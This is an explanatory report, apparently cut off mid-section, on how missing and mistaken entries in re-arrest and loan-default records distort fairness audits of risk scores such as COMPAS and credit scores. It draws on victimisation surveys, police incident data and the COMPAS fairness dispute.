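# Errors in re-arrest and loan default records, and their effect on fairness audits

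## What do re-arrest and default records stand for?

Courts, prisons and lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or stop repaying a loan. Developers build these models from past cases and take the outcomes from administrative records, using arrests in police or court files and seriously late payments in credit files. Fairness audits, which test whether a model's errors or scores differ between groups such as black and white defendants, mostly use the same records. These records are incomplete and sometimes wrong about what people did.

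Suppose a man leaves jail, burgles two houses over the next year and a half, and never comes to the attention of the police. Two years after his release, his file contains no new arrest. A woman never repays a loan from a payday lender, which makes small short-term loans. Her lender sends no data to credit bureaus, the companies that compile people's borrowing histories, so after two years her file contains no late payment. Both people count as successes in the data. If a model had rated them high risk, an auditor would count both ratings as mistakes.

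Both cases are plausible. According to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024), US lenders choose whether to report to the credit bureaus, and payday loans, car title loans and most buy-now-pay-later loans rarely or never appear in the bureaus' records. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that even a researcher with full access to police and court records would miss the many offences that nobody reports.

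### What the scores predict

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring tool that estimates a person's chance of re-arrest, reconviction or missing court. US judges consult these tools on bail and sometimes on sentencing, and parole boards consult them on release, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026). *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, a survey of pretrial tools, counted 11 whole states and another 178 counties that used one of a few common national instruments. In Europe, prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and the EU's AI Act classes recidivism prediction as a high-risk use of AI, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

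The outcome and the time window vary from tool to tool. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges use before trial, adds up points for nine facts, such as age and past convictions, to forecast a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines a "new criminal arrest" as any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons. Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN, and prisoners in its lower risk levels can earn extra time off for taking part in programmes. Its main outcome is a re-arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release, which includes arrests for drunk driving but not for other traffic offences. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reports that, among people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019, 27.0% met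 that definition within one year, 38.0% within two and 44.8% within three. The recorded rate of reoffending therefore depends partly on the follow-up period chosen.

The most common choice in the fairness literature is re-arrest within two years, largely because of COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores people from 1 to 10.

A credit score does a similar job for lenders, who use it to decide whether to accept an application and on what terms. The two main US brands, FICO and VantageScore, use a person's current credit file to predict default over the next 24 months. Gibbs and colleagues give the typical definition of default as four consecutive payments below the contractual minimum, which the industry calls "90 days past due". The usual label is therefore any account 90 or more days past due within 24 months, though lenders and researchers also use other definitions.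 The score is the model's log odds of default converted to a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. Because the scale is based on log odds, a fall from 800 to 700 adds far less predicted risk than a fall from 600 to 500.

### True outcome, label and error

Two symbols keep the event apart from its record. Write $Y^*$ for the true outcome: $Y^*=1$ if the person offends again, or really fails to repay. Write $Y$ for the label: $Y=1$ if the data contain a re-arrest or a 90-day delinquency. $A$ is the person's group, and $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model rates the person high risk. This is the notation of Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, who let the rate of disagreement between $Y$ and $Y^*$ depend on a person's features, group and true outcome. Averaged over everyone in group $a$, that rate splits into two numbers:

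$$m_a = P(Y=0 \mid Y^*=1, A=a), \qquad f_a = P(Y=1 \mid Y^*=0, A=a).$$

The first, $m_a$, is the rate of missed events. One example is the burglar above, a hidden reoffender, meaning a person who offended again but has no recorded re-arrest. The second, $f_a$, is the rate of false entries, such as the arrest of someone who did nothing, or a delinquency on an account that belongs to a stranger with the same name. Fogliato and colleagues set $f_a$ to zero in their main analysis for simplicity, though they say this is implausible.

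$m_a$ is a share of people, not offences. The police have ten chances to arrest someone who commits ten burglaries, so $m_a$ will normally be lower than the share of offences that lead to no arrest.

If $p^*_a$ is the true base rate, the share of group $a$ with $Y^*=1$, then the base rate in the data is

$$p_a = (1-m_a)\,p^*_a + f_a\,(1-p^*_a).$$

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, 500 in each group offend again, and there are no false entries. If the police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in both groups, each group shows a re-arrest rate of 30%. The level is wrong but the comparison between groups holds. If they arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the data show 40% against 30%, a gap that does not exist in behaviour. This second situation is differential label error: the error rate itself differs between groups. Fogliato and colleagues call it target variable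 bias. (Equal error is not harmless either, since it too can shift an audit's results.)

The gap between $Y$ and $Y^*$ matters even when a tool is presented only as a forecast of arrests, as the PSA is. Fogliato and colleagues point out that a crime harms society whether or not an arrest follows, and a court that detains someone on safety grounds is trying to prevent the crime. The target of COMPAS is less clear. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony *offence* within two years, but its 2009 validation study measured a fingerprintable *arrest* with a charge and a filing.

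### Four measures and one table

In 2016 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and everything above as high. Their counts for the two largest groups were these:

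| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest within two years | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest within two years | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The base rate of re-arrest is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Nearly every argument about the fairness of such tools turns on four further quantities:

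- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share rated high risk among people without the outcome. It is 805 out of 1,795 for black defendants, or 45%, and 23% for white defendants.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share rated low risk among people with the outcome: 532 out of 1,901, or 28%, for black defendants and 48% for white defendants.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share with the outcome among people rated high risk. Here that is 1,369 out of 2,174, or 63%, against 59%.
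- Calibration across groups holds if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Checking it takes the re-arrest rate at each score, so the table is too coarse.

An auditor can compute all four only with $Y$ as the outcome. A star marks the version that uses the true outcome, so FPR* is the share rated high risk among people who really did not reoffend.

ProPublica also made an error in its counts, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced to the two-year cutoff. The reporters dropped recently scored people who had no new arrest but kept those who had one. Applying the cutoff to everyone lowers the overall re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the PPVs. The FPR and FNR barely change because each is a share within a single row of the table, so the number of people in the other rows doesn't affect it.

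### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica based its claim of bias on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have a low-risk rating.

The critics started from the score instead of the outcome. Northpointe's researchers replied that the PPV was about the same for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the data with a standard test from educational and psychological measurement for whether a given score goes with the same chance of the outcome in each group. New arrests were recorded for 29% of white and 35% of black defendants in the low-risk band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. The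 score is close to calibrated, though slightly off in the low band.

Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had developed the scales for people under supervision after conviction, not for pretrial defendants, and that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. On the second point, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large imbalance in error rates remained even when only scores above 7 counted as high risk.

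She also showed why it had to. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. The tool correctly flags $(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,pn$ of them. By the definition of PPV, each correct flag comes with $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones. Divide the wrong flags by the $(1-p)n$ people without the outcome and the result is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

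For white defendants in Broward County, the three factors are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which multiply to the observed FPR of 23%. If their base rate were 51%, as it is for black defendants, and PPV and FNR stayed the same, the first factor would be 1.059 and the FPR would rise to 38%. When base rates differ and PPV is the same, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across groups. A designer can choose which measure to leave unequal, but the resulting gap may be large. Chouldechova calculated that, with PPV held at the white group's value, lowering the black FPR to the white level would raise the black FNR to around 0.7, so the tool would rate as low risk about 70% of the black defendants who were later re-arrested.

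Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result that needs no cutoff. They asked for calibration in each group, with scores that can be read as probabilities, and also for equal average scores across groups, both among people with the outcome (call that average $s_1$) and among people without it ($s_0$). Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate, so $p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$, or

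$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_1}.$$

If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must match. The only exception is $s_0=0$ and $s_1=1$, where the fraction is undefined and the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can approximately meet all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

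So COMPAS could pass the critics' tests and fail ProPublica's without either side having got its sums wrong.

### Arrests on both sides

The two camps agreed on the outcome variable. ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, and Flores and colleagues used "any arrest" over the same period. Kleinberg and colleagues took recidivism to mean future arrest and treated it as the "correct" answer about a defendant. ProPublica's own review of earlier work quotes a 2013 study by Canadian researchers, who suggested that bias within the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

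Chouldechova wrote in her discussion section that "a key limitation" of her analysis is that the data do not contain the outcome of interest, reoffending. Some people with $Y=0$ may well have reoffended, and if the groups differ in how often offenders get caught, the findings of a fairness audit may mislead.

Her equation is arithmetic, so it also holds with a star on every term. But the 51% and 39% that started the conflict are re-arrest rates. Equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the incompatibility result, and the Broward data can't show whether $p^*$ is equal across the groups or differs by more than the re-arrest rates do. Flores and colleagues wrote that the racial gap in re-arrest describes "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", not bias in the tool. That may be right, but it leaves open how much of the gap comes from behaviour and how much from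 policing, and an auditor needs to know this to judge whether the tool predicts reoffending fairly.

The same disagreement continues ten years later. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that people who warn that fairer algorithms are less accurate are measuring accuracy against biased re-arrest data, so the fairer algorithms may be no worse at predicting crime. They add that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. In a footnote, though, they concede that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. The lack of evidence for a difference in crime rates is therefore weak support for the claim that the rates are equal.

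## How many offences never lead to an arrest, and does the share differ by race?

Most crimes in the United States never lead to an arrest. Rough calculations from national figures suggest that police arrest someone for about a third of aggravated assaults, between a tenth and a fifth of robberies, and about one in twenty property crimes. The share also seems to differ by race, but much of the evidence on violence shows the opposite pattern from the evidence on drug offences.

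### From offence to arrest

A crime can drop out of the record at several points. Someone has to notice it, as the victim of a robbery always does but the owner of a drill stolen from a shed may not. Someone then has to tell the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) lists common reasons victims do not report a crime: they fear reprisal, do not want to get the offender into trouble, think the police would not or could not help, or regard the matter as private or trivial. A witness or a school official may call instead, and sometimes officers are already at the scene.

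The police then have to record the offence. In the US, most agencies now send details of each incident to the FBI through the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS). According to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), NIBRS does not track cases that police classify as "unfounded". Some agencies may also leave out incidents that end without an arrest.

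Next, someone has to identify a suspect. This is harder when victim and offender are strangers, the most common relationship in robbery. In Fogliato and colleagues' regression on NIBRS files, the odds of an arrest were less than half as high for a robbery by a stranger as for an otherwise similar robbery by someone the victim knew.

Police can clear a crime without arresting anyone. If they know who committed it and where that person is, they can close the case by "exceptional means" when the suspect has died, the prosecutor declines the case or the victim refuses to cooperate. Published clearance rates usually combine these closures with arrests. One arrest is also enough to clear an offence, so if only one of three robbers is arrested, the robbery counts as solved even though the other two have no arrest on record for it.

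### How many offences are left at the end

Most of what researchers know about unreported crime in the US comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS). Interviewers ask people aged 12 or older, in a national sample of households, about crimes they suffered in the previous six months, whether or not the police heard of them. Tapp and Coen report that in 2024 the police learned of 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations. Among property crimes, the share was 75% for motor vehicle theft, 41% for burglary and 25% for other household theft.

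The estimated share of some violent offences reported to police changed implausibly fast between 2023 and 2024. It rose from 42% to 73% for robbery and fell from 46% to 24% for rape and sexual assault. In 2024 the government tested a new questionnaire on half of the sample, so the published shares come from about 109,000 people instead of the usual 240,000. The crime analyst Jeff Asher noticed a similar jump for serious violence as a whole and, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, judged the smaller sample to be the most likely reason. Treating the two years as a range is safer than treating them as a trend. The 2024 shares are the latest available, because *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives no figures on reporting to police and the final 2025 report is due in 2027.

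On the police side, the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts clearances at 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes. Murder does better, at about 66.5% in 2025 according to Asher (2026), in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*. All these rates include exceptional means. For arrests alone, Fogliato and colleagues give a breakdown by offence from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. It is older and doesn't cover the whole country, but it allows a rough multiplication:

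| Offence | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 | Arrests as a share of offences known to police | Arrests as a share of all offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% | 24% | 6–11% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 24% | 10–18% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 50% | 29–35% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | 50% | about 20% |

Of every 1,000 robberies, the police learn of between 424 and 734 and make an arrest in 102 to 176, so more than 800 lead to no arrest. For property crime, the police learn of 30.5% of offences and clear 17.4% of those, or 5.3% of all offences. The share that leads to an arrest is lower still, because some offences are cleared without one.

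These products are crude because they combine different years and places, and the categories don't match exactly. The police figure in the top row covers only forcible rape, while the survey category also includes other sexual assaults. The products are also too high, because some offences that people report never end up in a police file.

The survey's count of crime may be too low as well. Half of the 2024 sample answered the new questionnaire, so the two versions can be compared for the same year. The old version gave 4.1 million simple assaults and the new one 5.4 million. For rape and sexual assault, the figures were about 561,000 and 911,000. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, points out that the gap between versions was generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report. If police learned of none of the extra simple assaults, the share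 reported would drop from 40% to 31%, and the share ending in an arrest from 20% to about 16%.

Each label describes a person, who may have committed several offences. Suppose each robbery carries a 15% chance of arrest, independently of the others. Someone who commits one robbery then has an 85% chance of never being arrested for it. The chance of having no arrest falls to $0.85^5$, or 44%, after five robberies and to 20% after ten. On this simple model, reoffenders with no arrest are mostly people who offend rarely. But Fogliato and colleagues cite criminological research that found most offenders commit only a few crimes a year, while a small group commit more than 100 and run a low risk of arrest for each one. The missed-event rate $m_a$ therefore depends on how often the members of a group offend and how skilled they are at avoiding arrest, as well as on what the police do.

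### Three ways to estimate what the records miss

Victim surveys are the only one of the three main methods that covers unreported crime across a whole country, but they miss many offences. They can't count murders, because the victim can't be interviewed, or drug sales, which have no victim to interview. The NCVS covers crimes against persons and households, so it excludes shoplifting. It also leaves out children under 12 and people in institutions, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Only about 49% of the people selected in 2024 answered (Lohr, 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*), and the published margins of error don't allow for bias from missing or mistaken answers. A victim can describe an attacker's apparent race but usually can't help a researcher find out whether the attacker was on bail.

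Police incident files give details of each offence, including the recorded race of victim and offender, the weapon, the place and whether an arrest followed, but they cover only offences known to police. NIBRS files also have no identifier for offenders, so a researcher can't tell whether one person committed ten burglaries or ten people did. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, stress the importance of considering police counts and victim surveys together.

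The remaining method is to ask people what crimes they have committed and compare their answers with their arrest files. This is the most direct way to estimate $m_a$, because it links offences and arrests for the same person. But people can forget, hide or exaggerate their offences. Fogliato and colleagues also observe that self-report studies, such as the Pathways to Desistance study in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, have mainly covered young people in particular places. It is risky to apply the studies' results to a 40-year-old defendant in another state. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) have proposed a way to estimate the unobserved offences of different demographic groups, which is relevant to how far an audit's results would change.

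Reporting also varies by place, so a national average can mislead a local auditor. Wang and Thompson (2025), in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, pooled four years of the NCVS to get steadier figures. Police learned of 38% of violent victimisations of city residents, 43% for suburban residents and 51% for rural residents. For rape and sexual assault, the shares were 13%, 29% and 52%. Robbery, by contrast, was reported more often by city residents (63%) than by suburban residents (49%).

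The same problem arises between districts of a single city. In 2021, Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova based a simulation on a victim survey from Bogotá, where the share of crimes that residents report varies by district. A model trained on reported crime shifted its predicted hot spots away from districts with high crime and low reporting.

Where racial groups live in different places, these local differences can produce racial differences, but the direction isn't obvious. City residents are less likely overall to report violence, but Fogliato and colleagues also cite evidence that violence is generally more likely to be reported when the victim is black.

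### Drug arrests

Criminologists have long worried, especially for drug offences, that arrests measure some groups' offending better than others'. In their review, *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) observe that most tests of risk assessment instruments for racial bias nevertheless treat arrest as an unbiased measure of crime. They think racial differences in how well arrests reflect offending may be a key way the instruments become biased.

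A drug sale has a willing buyer, so nobody has an obvious reason to report it. Police mostly find drug offences by stopping, searching and watching people, and they often discover the offence and the offender at the same time. Dividing drug arrests by the drug offences in police files therefore gives a misleadingly high arrest rate, because both numbers leave out the offences that police missed. Self-reports are the main alternative for estimating how many drug offences lead to an arrest.

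Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups admit to using drugs in the past year, and police arrest 1% of one group and 0.5% of the other for possession. A user in the more heavily policed group has a 10% chance of arrest, and a user in the other has a 5% chance.

Fogliato and colleagues write that there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for offences that police actively look for, such as drug and traffic offences. Much of the evidence they cite concerns police stops, in New York and nationwide, which is indirect because a stop is not an arrest. *To predict and serve?*, a 2016 paper by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, offers more direct evidence. It compares drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national survey of self-reported drug use. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the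 city, but arrests were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods.

This comparison has weaknesses too. Lum and Isaac's estimate applies national patterns of drug use to local residents, so it would miss a neighbourhood where use was unusually high. It also covers use but not selling. Two groups could use drugs equally often while one sold more, or sold more in the open, where police can see it. Self-reported selling would be a fairer comparison for dealing arrests, although people have more reason to lie about selling than about using. The evidence is enough to make drug arrests suspect as a label, but not to put a single number on how much $m_a$ differs by race.

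### The case for violent arrests

One response is to leave out drug arrests. Several recent validations of risk tools count only re-arrests for violence, and Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp wrote in 2016 that such arrests were "the most unbiased criterion" available. If they are right, an auditor can avoid most of the racial difference in label error by counting only violent re-arrests, which are in the same data.

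The best argument for this view comes from what victims say about their attackers. Suppose victims describe a share $b$ of violent offenders as black and the rest as white, and black people make up a share $a$ of those arrested for violence. Then

$$\frac{\text{arrest rate for black offenders}}{\text{arrest rate for white offenders}} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

If black people were 40% of both offenders and arrestees, the ratio would be 1, meaning that police arrest the two groups at the same rate. If they were 50% of arrestees instead, the ratio would be 1.5. These arrest rates count unreported offences because the survey covers crimes that nobody reported. The two shares roughly match for the violent crimes that both data sources cover. In a 2018 study of racial disproportion in state prisons, Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that arrests for violence could serve as an almost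 racially unbiased measure of involvement in violent crime.

Two other arguments support theirs. Officers have much less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for cannabis possession. Studies that follow violent offences in police files have also tended to find that police arrest black offenders *less* often than white ones. Stewart D'Alessio and Lisa Stolzenberg found this for robbery and assault in 2003.

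Fogliato and colleagues accept that the match between victims' descriptions and arrests suggests that black and white offenders are arrested at similar rates on average, but they object that an average can hide large differences. Police might arrest black offenders more often than white ones in one city and less often in another, and the statewide rates could still be equal. Because a risk tool scores individuals, arrest labels that are fair only statewide can still be systematically wrong for the people in each city.

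### 3.5 million violent incidents

To break down the average, Fogliato and colleagues used NIBRS files from 2007 to 2016 for the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through the system in 2014. These include Michigan, Tennessee, Virginia and Colorado, but not Florida, where ProPublica's COMPAS data come from. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white, and dropped those that police closed by exceptional means. This left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three quarters of them simple assaults.

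| Offence | Incidents | Black offenders, share of incidents | Arrest rate, black offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 52% | 67% | 73% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 31% | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 76% | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 46% | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 39% | 43% | 57% |

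The arrest rates in the table leave out unreported offences. Across all five offence types, police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. The gap is large for robbery and both kinds of assault, and small for murder and rape.

The arrest rate also varies with the victim's race. Most violence happens between people of the same race, and in the assault data the arrest rate was highest when offender and victim were both white and lowest when both were black. For aggravated assault, those rates were 62% and 43%, and the rate was 51% when one was black and the other white, regardless of which was the offender.

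Police records mostly class Hispanic people as white, so the white column mixes two groups whose arrest rates may differ. The files also don't show which arrests were wrongful, and those arrests would be false entries in the label. Agencies that submit only incidents with an arrest would appear to have very high arrest rates. That might explain some of the variation between states, where the arrest rate for simple assault ranges from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont.

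### Memphis and Nashville

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from differences between places. Of the states that Fogliato and colleagues describe for simple assault, Tennessee had the largest racial gap, at 20 percentage points. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates.

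This produces a racial gap even if black and white offenders within each city are equally likely to be arrested. If each city had 1,000 assaults, Memphis would have 890 black and 110 white offenders, each with a 26% chance of arrest. Nashville would have 570 black and 430 white offenders, each with a 54% chance. Across the two cities, police would arrest 37% of the black offenders and 48% of the white ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. With the real numbers of incidents, the combined gap was 15 points, and Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders but 5% of those by white offenders.

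Detroit has a similar effect in Michigan. It accounted for 36% of the state's assaults by black offenders and 2% of those by white offenders. Its arrest rate was 20%, compared with 43% in the rest of the state. South Carolina has no single city like this, but agencies with a larger share of black offenders still tended to have lower arrest rates. Across the 16 states, the average gap within a state was 6 percentage points for simple assault, less than half the overall gap. Comparing offenders within the same agency usually shrank the gap further, but did not eliminate it everywhere.

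The racial gap can still bias an audit, because the missed-event rate $m_a$ is an average over everyone in the group, whatever the reason for each missed arrest. If an auditor pools Memphis and Nashville, a larger share of assaults by black offenders than by white offenders will be missing from the data, even if every officer in both cities treats black and white suspects identically. Auditing each city separately would avoid most of that error, but many jurisdictions don't have enough data to do this.

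Fogliato and colleagues discuss two explanations for why agencies with more black offenders make fewer arrests. One is "benign neglect", the idea that police put less effort into crimes against black victims, particularly less serious ones. This fits the small gaps for murder and rape, where police have less choice about whether to investigate. Staffing figures don't support it, since the number of officers per incident was unrelated to the share of black offenders, although officers can be present and still not investigate.

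The other explanation is distrust. People who have experienced police misconduct or constant street stops may not help the police find a suspect, and witnesses may fear retaliation. NIBRS has little information on cooperation. The one available measure is the share of cases police close because the victim refuses to cooperate, which did not differ by race. It is a weak test because it leaves out cases in which police identified no one because people stayed silent. Differences in local law and record-keeping could also contribute. For example, some places require an arrest after a report of domestic violence, which would raise their arrest rate for simple assault.

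### A race coefficient that changes sign

Earlier researchers usually predicted arrest from the offender's race and other features of the incident using a regression, then read the coefficient on race as the remaining racial difference. Fogliato and colleagues did this too, fitting a separate logistic regression for each offence. They controlled for age, sex, the victim's race, injury, weapons, the time and place of the incident, the state, the year and several features of the police agency.

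White robbers had 27% higher odds of arrest than black robbers in similar incidents. White offenders' odds were 4% higher for simple assault and 3% higher for aggravated assault. The corresponding odds ratios are the exponentials of the logistic regression coefficients, which were 0.24, 0.04 and 0.03. For rape and murder, the coefficients were not statistically significant at the study's 1% level. The share of black offenders in the agency's area mattered far more than the individual offender's race.

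These numbers have a clear meaning only if the model has the right form, so Fogliato and colleagues tested its form. A correct model should give the same race coefficient whatever mix of incidents it is fitted to. They grouped the incidents by one feature at a time, such as the victim's race or the offender's age, and refitted the model to 100 random resamples from each group. If the coefficient changes by more than chance would explain, the original estimate combined different relationships, and its size and sign depend on the proportions of each. Murder had too few cases for this test.

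The coefficient varied for all four of the other offences. When the victim was white, white offenders were usually more likely than black offenders to be arrested. The difference was smaller when the victim was black, and it reversed for rape and simple assault. For assault, the coefficient was positive in agencies with racially mixed offenders, but weak or negative in agencies where most offenders were of one race. It was strong for middle-aged offenders and weak for young and old ones.

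So the regression can't give a single "effect of race" on arrest, and earlier studies that reported one relied on a similar assumption about the form of the model. A 2019 study by Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger, which used a different method, found that incidents with black offenders were less likely to lead to an arrest overall. But when a black and a white person committed a crime together, so that the place, the victim and the police force were the same for both, the black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested.

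### Offences the police never heard about

The NIBRS analysis covers only offences known to the police. Police learn of fewer than half of violent victimisations, so lower arrest rates for black offenders in police records don't prove that a larger share of all their offences goes without an arrest. If black victims report more often, and most violence is within racial groups, police will hear about a larger share of black offenders' crimes, which could cancel out the lower arrest rate.

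The gap in reporting would have to be large to cancel out the gap in arrest rates exactly. If police make arrests in 42% of the violent offences they hear of by black offenders and 56% of those by white offenders, they would need to hear of about 52% of all violent offences by black offenders and 39% of those by white offenders. About 22% of all violent offences in each group would then lead to an arrest. A reporting gap like this might explain why Beck and Blumstein found that arrests matched victims' descriptions, even though police files show lower arrest rates for black offenders. Alternatively, the 16 states may differ from the rest of the country, or incidents with a single offender may differ from those with several.

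The case for using violent arrests as a label is therefore reasonable for a national average but weak for any particular place or offence. It also helps little with the most common label, any new arrest, which combines drug arrests with robbery and assault arrests. Police probably catch a larger share of black people's drug offences than of white people's, but in many places they catch a smaller share of the robberies and assaults by black people that they know about. Whether the total overstates or understates black defendants' reoffending relative to white defendants' depends on which crimes people commit in a jurisdiction and how its police work.

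## What goes wrong in the criminal records themselves?

An arrest can be missing from an auditor's file, and an arrest in the file doesn't always mean a new offence. These errors are probably few compared with the offences that never lead to an arrest. But some occur at different rates for different races, and one mistake raised the re-arrest rate by about a quarter in what may be the most widely used dataset in fairness research.

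### Arrests across the border

ProPublica took its criminal records from the clerk of Broward County, so an arrest in Miami, in the next county south, would not normally appear in them. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) notes the same limit in its records from Harris County, Texas.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Multistate Criminal History Patterns of Prisoners Released in 30 States* (2015) shows how much a single state's records can understate re-arrest. Durose, Snyder and Cooper followed a sample of people who left prison in 2005 and collected their arrest records from all 50 states. They then compared the five-year re-arrest rate in those records with the rate in the releasing state's records alone. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

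| Group | Re-arrest rate, national records | Re-arrest rate, releasing state only | Re-arrested people whom the state file misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.6% | 71.9% | 6% |
| White | 73.1% | 67.2% | 8% |
| Black | 80.8% | 76.6% | 5% |
| Hispanic | 75.3% | 71.6% | 5% |
| No out-of-state arrest before release | 76.0% | 73.8% | 3% |
| Out-of-state arrest before release | 78.4% | 66.1% | 16% |

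State files have differential label error because they miss arrests in other states, and white people were more likely to have been re-arrested only in another state. The gap in re-arrest rates between black and white people is therefore 9.4 percentage points in the state files and 7.7 in the national records.

The bottom two rows are worse because the order reverses. People with an earlier out-of-state arrest had the higher re-arrest rate nationally but the lower one in state files. A model trained on state files could therefore treat an out-of-state record as a sign of low risk.

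The share of people arrested in another state within five years ranged from 6% to 26%, depending on the state. A county file also lacks arrests made elsewhere in its own state, which these figures don't count as missing.

### Missing results, sealed cases and absent agencies

SEARCH, a consortium that surveys state record systems, found that at the end of 2020 an average of 69% of arrests in state databases had a final case outcome. Some of the other cases were presumably still open, but outcomes also get lost between the court and the database. Virginia's courts send outcomes electronically, and *Central Criminal Records Exchange Progress on Unapplied Criminal History Information* (2024) explains that an outcome attaches to a person's record automatically only if the outcome has no errors and the record includes a matching arrest with fingerprints.

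If an arrest record is missing the outcome of the case, that can make a conviction label wrong, though it doesn't affect a re-arrest label. Suppose 600 of 1,000 arrests end in conviction and 31% of the outcomes are missing at random. The file then contains 414 convictions, and a researcher who reads each blank as "not convicted" gets a conviction rate of 41% instead of 60%. Dropping the records with blank outcomes fixes this only if those cases resemble the rest.

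Sealing can hide the arrest as well as the outcome. By July 2023, 35 states had ratified a compact for sharing criminal records for purposes outside criminal justice, such as job checks. The compact excludes sealed records (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024, *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*). The effect on labels depends on what a state seals. Sealing dismissed cases removes some arrests of innocent people, but also arrests of guilty people whose cases collapsed. A researcher who gets the file after sealing can't tell how many arrests were removed.

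The FBI's national crime statistics have a different gap. In January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting summary counts and took only incident-level data through NIBRS, but many agencies, including the New York and Los Angeles police, had not yet switched. Statisticians now fill such gaps with estimates, and the national figures for 2024 rely on this estimation programme, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *BJS releases reports on violent and property crime in the United States* (2026). The gap doesn't remove arrests from anyone's criminal history, so it doesn't affect re-arrest labels. It does affect estimates of how many offences lead to an arrest if they use 2021 data, because the agencies that had switched may not be typical.

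### Records linked to the wrong person, or to nobody

Researchers often have no fingerprint number and must match people to arrests by name and date of birth. Goggins and DeBacco describe this method as unreliable, since two people can share both. Typing errors, nicknames and aliases also cause researchers to miss true matches.

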